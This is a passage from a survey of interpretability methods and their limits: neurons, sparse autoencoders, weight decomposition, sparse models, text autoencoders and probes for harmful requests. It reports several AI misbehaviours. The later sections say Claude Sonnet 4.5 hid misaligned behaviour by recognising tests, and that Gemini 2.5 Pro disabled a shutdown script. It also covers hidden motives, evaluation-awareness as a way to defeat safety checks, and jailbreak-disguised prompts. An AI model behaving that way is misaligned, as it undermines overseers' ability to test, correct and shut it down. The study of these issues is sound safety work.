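| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply. That number matters more than the share to someone who has to read an explanation. In the model that Goodfire tested, counting the shared expert as kept raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

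The post also suggests that routing makes experts' neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

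Predicting every kind of text almost normally takes hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many for a readable graph, but a single behaviour may need far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. They chose the neurons with relevance patching, which estimates each neuron's effect without a separate run for each. On subject–verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

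If that holds more widely, a dictionary adds reconstruction error without making the circuit smaller. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. A researcher can check this for a particular feature by measuring how closely its input and output directions match those of a single neuron. If they match, intervening on the neuron tests almost the same hypothesis without reconstruction error.

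### What neurons write

Labels based on what activates a neuron are poor guides to its effects, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases. Its automatic description does not mention John.

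Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with a "lens", which turns a model's activations into something people can partly understand, usually a set of likely tokens (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). They then switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

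The 1% figure is consistent with many neurons having mixed inputs. A neuron could contribute one concept on one prompt, and the same vector could serve another purpose on the next. The figure would exclude this case because it covers only what a neuron contributes at once. The figure does imply that a researcher who checks what a neuron contributes on a particular prompt will usually find one thing to predict.

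Individual neurons are still a poor target for testing claims about facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that changing one neuron never changed the model's behaviour on their tasks. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact. We should therefore expect ablating a single neuron to leave the model's answer unchanged even if the neuron's description is right, and the hypothesis should be about the group of neurons.

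Shone and Dunlap (2026) also compared neurons with trained methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons without labelled examples, based partly on what made the neurons fire and partly on what they contributed. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering. SAE features did much worse than trained methods in the steering tests by Wu and colleagues, but the two studies used different tests, so this doesn't establish that neurons steer better than SAE features.

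They also used neurons to study "unlearning", in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The neurons provided an explanation that the model's answers alone could not, because a model may answer wrongly whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

### Splitting up the weights

Neurons cover only the MLPs and leave out attention. Parameter decomposition covers both in principle, because it divides the weights that do the computing into parts, not the activations they produce. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). In a later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

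W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u. A small extra network estimates each part's importance on the current input as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so only parts with g = 1 are sure to stay intact, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. Another penalty keeps the g values low, so that few parts count as important on each input.

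Unlike SAE training, the method's training includes an intervention. On each training input, it tests whether a part is unimportant by partially removing it along with many others.

This should help against the memorised feature in Olah's absolute-value layer. No weights in the layer detect the whole recurring input, so a part that detected it could appear only if another part cancelled it. Random multipliers would break the cancellation and change the output. This argument depends on the importance estimates being right, and a combination of removals that training rarely samples could still have an unexpected effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, which is a useful test but much easier than recovering those of a language model.

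*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a different decomposition to GPT-2 small. One of its tasks is to continue a span of years with a later year. The paper ranks 9,208 MLP units by their estimated contribution to this task. GPT-5.5 then labelled top-ranked units using ordinary text unrelated to the task, so the labels could not influence the ranking.

The nine units shown are the top three in each of three layers. Six have labels related to numbers, quantities, measures or time, including the highest-ranked unit, labelled "numeric/year". The other three are labelled "punctuation/function", "species/name" and "mixed lexical". Six out of nine is encouraging for labels written without reference to the task. However, each label describes only the 20 strongest activations in 2,048 tokens, about 1%, and each unit's contribution is an estimate that would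 need to be confirmed by ablating the unit. The "species/name" unit would be the most informative to ablate, because if removing it hurts the model's choice of years, its label is incomplete.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single method to prove best. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and suggests parameter decomposition for attention. Using it there would address the largest omission in both neuron studies and ordinary attribution graphs, which do not explain why the model attends where it does.

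### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a small transformer's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Sparse dictionaries instead limit how many features are active.

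The researchers tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

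Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing only the circuit destroyed that performance. The removal test is similar to the independence test that most of the known circuits in GPT-2 failed when Shi and colleagues applied it. Mean ablation is lenient in one respect, because the circuit can still rely on anything that stays constant across the task.

The bracket circuit passed a more demanding test, in which researchers used it to predict a mistake they had not yet seen and could not have predicted from a summary of the model's successes. The model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from open brackets over the preceding text, so the average shrinks as the text gets longer. If one open bracket contributes 1 and everything else 0, the average is 0.1 over ten tokens but only 0.01 over a hundred. The researchers therefore predicted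 that long lists would make the model lose track of the nesting, and this happened.

The method's main limit is that it explains the sparse model rather than the one people use. Sparse models are much less capable for the same amount of training compute, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that changing a unit in the sparse model can change the ordinary model's behaviour. These results were preliminary, and bridges bring back the reconstruction error that the sparse model avoids.

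### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, use one model to describe an activation in text, instead of as a list of features, and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Researchers can therefore calculate an FVU and compare it with an SAE's on the same activations. A description can also express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as who did what to whom.

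A description can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false statements, and the autoencoders do invent details. For example, an activation might represent a French city without specifying which, while the description mentions Lyon. If the second model has learned to treat any French city's name as "a city in France", the invented name does not reduce the training reward. Training rewards the description as a whole, so the FVU does not show which statements contributed to the reward.

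Editing the description gives a way to check. If r is the activation rebuilt from the original description and r′ the one rebuilt after the edit, the researcher can compare how far each is from the real activation. If "a French city" gives as good a reconstruction as "Lyon", there is no evidence for Lyon. The same edit can serve as an intervention:

new x = x + (r′ − r)

This changes the activation only by the effect of the edit and leaves the reconstruction error in place, much as an error node does. If the description says that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing that word to "habit" should change the end of the line. The test still needs the usual controls, such as editing an unrelated statement so that the activation moves equally far.

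Anthropic also tested the autoencoders in an audit where auditors had to discover a model's hidden motive. They succeeded 12% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% without them. These rates measure how useful the descriptions are as leads rather than how accurate they are, since a description with several invented details could still lead an auditor to the right topic, and an accurate one could leave out the motive.

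Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations concerns internal states that a model can put into words. These states are good targets for interventions because the expected effects are easy to state. If a state stands for "Paris", replacing it with the one for "Rome" should change the answers to several questions about the city, not just make the word "Rome" more likely. However, the method is limited because it looks for words. It may not, for example, usefully explain the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

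The lenses used for this kind of reading have a similar limit. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It always returns some tokens, even when no token can express what the activation represents. For this reason, mischief describes the output of a lens as only "maybe causally relevant".

### The methods on one scale

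The published results use different models and tasks, so the table shows what each method has demonstrated, not a ranking:

| Method | What it covers | How much behaviour it keeps | How its interventions fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Activations at one place in the model | GPT-4 as good as a model with 10% of its compute | 84–92% of steered responses scored 0 in the test by Wu and colleagues |
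| Neurons, Tigges and colleagues | MLPs only | Loss up 2.9% with 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons | Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage |
| Neurons, Shone and Dunlap | MLPs only | – | Changing a fact usually took many neurons |
| Weight parts, Bushnaq and colleagues | All weights in principle | Output preserved in toy networks | Random removals are part of training |
| Weight-sparse models | The whole of a small, specially trained model | Isolated circuits still do simple tasks | Removing a circuit destroyed the ability, and one circuit predicted a new failure |
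| Natural language autoencoders | One activation at a time | Depends on the reconstruction | 12% of audits succeeded, against under 3% without them |

Of the three, neurons have the strongest case for leaving less unexplained than SAE features in the MLPs of a large, ordinary model. They have no reconstruction error and need no extra training, and in the one direct comparison, their circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. But that comparison covers only selected tasks, and the 73% figure comes from strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

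A fair comparison would test all the methods on one model and a fixed set of behaviours. Researchers would allow each method the same number of units and record their predictions before any intervention. The score would include the features, neurons or sentences that had no effect, and any side effects. The comparison should also include a control with random weights.

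## Deciding what a partly confirmed explanation can be used for

An explanation that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained and fails some of its tests may still be good enough, depending on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What would refute it | How much the unexplained part matters |
|---|---|---|
| The component contributes to the behaviour | A fair intervention on it has no more effect than the controls | Very little |
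| The component is the main cause | Another cause with a larger effect | A lot, unless it is smaller than the component's own effect |
| An edit will change only the target behaviour | One unwanted change | A lot wherever it overlaps with the edit |
| The model has no hidden mechanism of a given kind | One such mechanism anywhere | All of it matters |

Suppose a model's top answer leads the next best one by 10 logits. Removing a feature cuts this lead by 4, while removing unrelated features active on the same token cuts it by about 0.2. The feature contributes to the answer, and finding out later what produces the other 6 logits would not change that. The claim could still be wrong if the intervention was misleading, for example because it worked through a dormant pathway. Better controls might fix that problem, but a larger dictionary wouldn't.

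Suppose other known features supply 1 of the remaining 6 logits and the other 5 are unexplained. The feature is the largest single cause if those 5 logits come from many small sources, but not if they come from one mechanism. Reducing the unexplained amount to 3 would settle whether the feature is the largest cause only if no large effects cancel within that amount, such as +8 from one mechanism and −5 from another.

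A researcher who claims that an edit changes only its target has to check everything else the model does. She can calculate how much the edit overlaps with known features, but not with features that haven't been identified, so she also has to test unrelated prompts. If she finds no side effects on 300 random prompts, the true rate is probably below 1% (the one-sided 95% limit). A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still produce nearly 10,000 side effects daily. The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompts she sampled.

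The claim that a model has no hidden mechanism is the hardest to support, because the mechanism could be in the part of the computation that the features miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

If a dictionary has an 8% chance of containing the feature that would reveal a mechanism, failing to find the feature is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of such a mechanism should lower her estimate only to 9.3%. To get down to 1%, she would need a search that finds such mechanisms 91% of the time. The rate for real dictionaries may be higher or lower than 8%, but she can estimate how often her search succeeds by planting similar mechanisms in copies of the model and counting how many it finds.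 In Anthropic's audits with natural language autoencoders, for instance, auditors found the hidden motive 12% of the time.

### Detecting harmful requests

A method with a large unexplained part could still be useful, so researchers have compared SAEs with simpler tools. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using SAE features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their training set combined harmful prompts with ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained.

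They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected a detector that used only a few features to do well on the new prompts, because it could learn fewer accidental patterns from the training data.

The baseline was a linear probe on the whole activation. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new prompts. Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

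Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that this does not test whether SAEs give a complete description of activations. A classifier limited to a few readable concepts might not generalise better than one without that limit, even with a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

The objection is fair, but it does not apply to another of their tests. In that test, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, so the probe could use every feature. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activation on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on new prompts. If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on reconstructions would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly on the new prompts, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe. The reconstruction error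 therefore contained information needed for the task, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

The comparison also understates how useful the SAEs were. While checking which SAE features separated the two classes, the team found one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this and similar faults before the final comparison, and these corrections probably helped the linear probe too.

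### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the activation itself, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

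If a researcher tries many SAE classifiers and reports the best test score, that score can beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the five baselines would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

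With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which readable features might help more:

- With as few as two training examples, or with one class making up as little as 5% of the data, adding SAEs brought no meaningful improvement.
- When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE classifier did no better on average than logistic regression.
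- On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

One feature shows how the last of these failures can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase, so its label should have specified English.

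The choice of baseline also made a large difference. SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole prompt too. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, so the sample was probably small.) *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the team looked harder for a strong baseline.

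Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point on the usefulness of SAEs, and they acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage in classification. Still, their results and the steering results from Wu and colleagues together give researchers a strong reason to use a simpler tool when they already know which concept to detect or change and have labelled examples.

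### Finding concepts nobody has listed

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts most of this but argues that it concerns the wrong kind of task. Researchers supply the concept in classification and steering, but in discovery they are trying to find one. For example, they might look for something in medical records that predicts an illness, or for an unexpected property of a text that biases a model's answers. A linear probe needs labels for a concept, so it can't be trained to detect one that nobody has thought of.

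The question-mark feature is a small example of such a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar one in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also have found this without an SAE, since an ordinary logistic regression classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. SAEs are still practical because labelled dictionaries already exist for some models, and they can separate patterns that a single classifier would combine.

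An incomplete dictionary can also be useful for discovery. A researcher can use one that contains 8% of a model's features to find a true and surprising hypothesis, then test it by other means. But that dictionary can't provide a complete list of what the model represents. Marks points out that many people hoped SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and accurate account of the model, and thinks they should revise their expectations considerably.

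### Full understanding or measurable results

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues for it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can be misleading. A proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know she had made.

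He also argues that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until the error goes away gets no warning that the fix is about to fail.

Gao also thinks full understanding is a goal that researchers can measure progress towards. They can test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and make the test stricter as methods improve. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers use weaker ones for now. As evidence of progress, he compares the Mary and John circuit, with over two dozen attention heads, to circuits in weight-sparse models that explain tasks of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels. (He acknowledges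 that his team trained those models to be readable, which makes the comparison harder.)

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, argues for judging methods by their results on measurable "proxy tasks", chosen to stand in for a long-term aim, or "North Star". The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. It concluded that it had learned little from this, because nobody knew what a lower but still non-zero error allowed them to do. The paper describes the approximation error of learned dictionaries as showing "no signs of going away" and lists self-repair among the other obstacles to complete reverse engineering.

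The Google DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. The team concludes that a very incomplete understanding was enough for this audit.

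That is true if the conclusion is that something along this direction was suppressing the bad behaviour. Treating 8% as the rate at which the model would misbehave if it did not recognise the tests also requires that the edit changed only its awareness of being tested. The vector might also have weakened the model's caution in general. The essay calls checking for such side effects a core difficulty. A random change of the same size and tests of caution in situations that look nothing like an evaluation would both be useful controls.

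The pragmatic strategy allows researchers to test mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, and its only condition is that researchers try simple methods first. In one of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did no internal analysis. This is good evidence about the cause of the behaviour in that setting, but it does not show that the model never resists shutdown for another reason.

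*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if researchers judge interpretability by comparing its task scores with those of methods that need fewer resources, they will keep the work that scores well rather than the work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

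A commenter on Gao's essay, however, argues that full understanding is unattainable even one question at a time, because being certain of any answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Neel Nanda objected to Cammarata's essay on similar grounds. He likewise does not expect researchers ever to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, according to an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

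The disagreement is partly about which claims matter. Partial methods can support the claim that a component contributes to a behaviour and, with enough tests, a limited claim about an edit. Only something close to full understanding could rule out every hidden mechanism, and nobody has that for a large model. Gao is right that an incomplete explanation is dangerous if a model's worst behaviour comes from the unexplained part. But that danger doesn't make full understanding achievable in time to be useful, and until researchers have it, they have to rely on searches for hidden mechanisms with a measured detection rate.

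Anthropic has also become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading their output.

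### How Anthropic words its conclusions

System cards are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, and Anthropic's 2026 cards included evidence from inside the model. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" attribution graphs, SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes using probes to monitor for signs of concerning behaviour. Both descriptions are modestly worded and don't imply that the methods would find everything.

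The broader conclusions are stated as likelihoods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". This is a probabilistic claim that a model has no hidden mechanism of a given kind. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, about its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes it used, and its alignment assessment. Each argument supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

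Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of two checks half the time. If the checks are independent, it passes both 25% of the time. If it passes by recognising that it is being tested, and this works equally well on both checks, it still passes both 50% of the time. The report lists undetected awareness of evaluations among its limitations.

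Events outside interpretability can also change these conclusions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Its section on cyberattacks says Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

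The strength of a "no indication" finding depends on how likely the search was to find something. Readers can't judge that without a detection rate, and "low" has no agreed numerical meaning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk was still low in November for the next models, but complains that such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes" once Anthropic has gathered the data.

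### What a report of an intervention study should state

The following invented report gives a reader enough to judge the result:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These features contribute to the model's answers. The study does not test whether they are the main cause |
| Number tried | 160 prompts, of which 40 gave a testable hypothesis, with one intervention on each |
| Criterion, fixed in advance | The answer's logit falls by between half and twice the predicted amount. 22 of 40 passed |
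| Controls | Unrelated features active on the same tokens, with changes of the same size. 3 of 40 passed |
| Size of the unexplained part | FVU of 0.24 on these prompts, and completeness of 0.70 for the pruned graphs, with attention frozen |
| Failures | 18, with the predicted and measured change for each. Follow-up tests found self-repair in 7 and absorption in 4. The other 7 have no known cause |

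The number of prompts tried should include those the researchers gave up on. Here, 55% of the interventions succeeded, but only 14% of the prompts led to a confirmed prediction. Someone deciding whether to use the method on a new prompt needs the 14% figure.

Researchers should judge control interventions by the same criterion as the real ones. They should also measure the unexplained part on the prompts they studied, since a dictionary's average FVU on web text may be much lower than its FVU on unusual prompts.

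Failures should stay in the count even after the researchers explain them, and a cause proposed only after seeing the result needs its own test. The 7 failures with no known cause are worth describing in the most detail, because another researcher is most likely to find something missing from the explanation by studying them.
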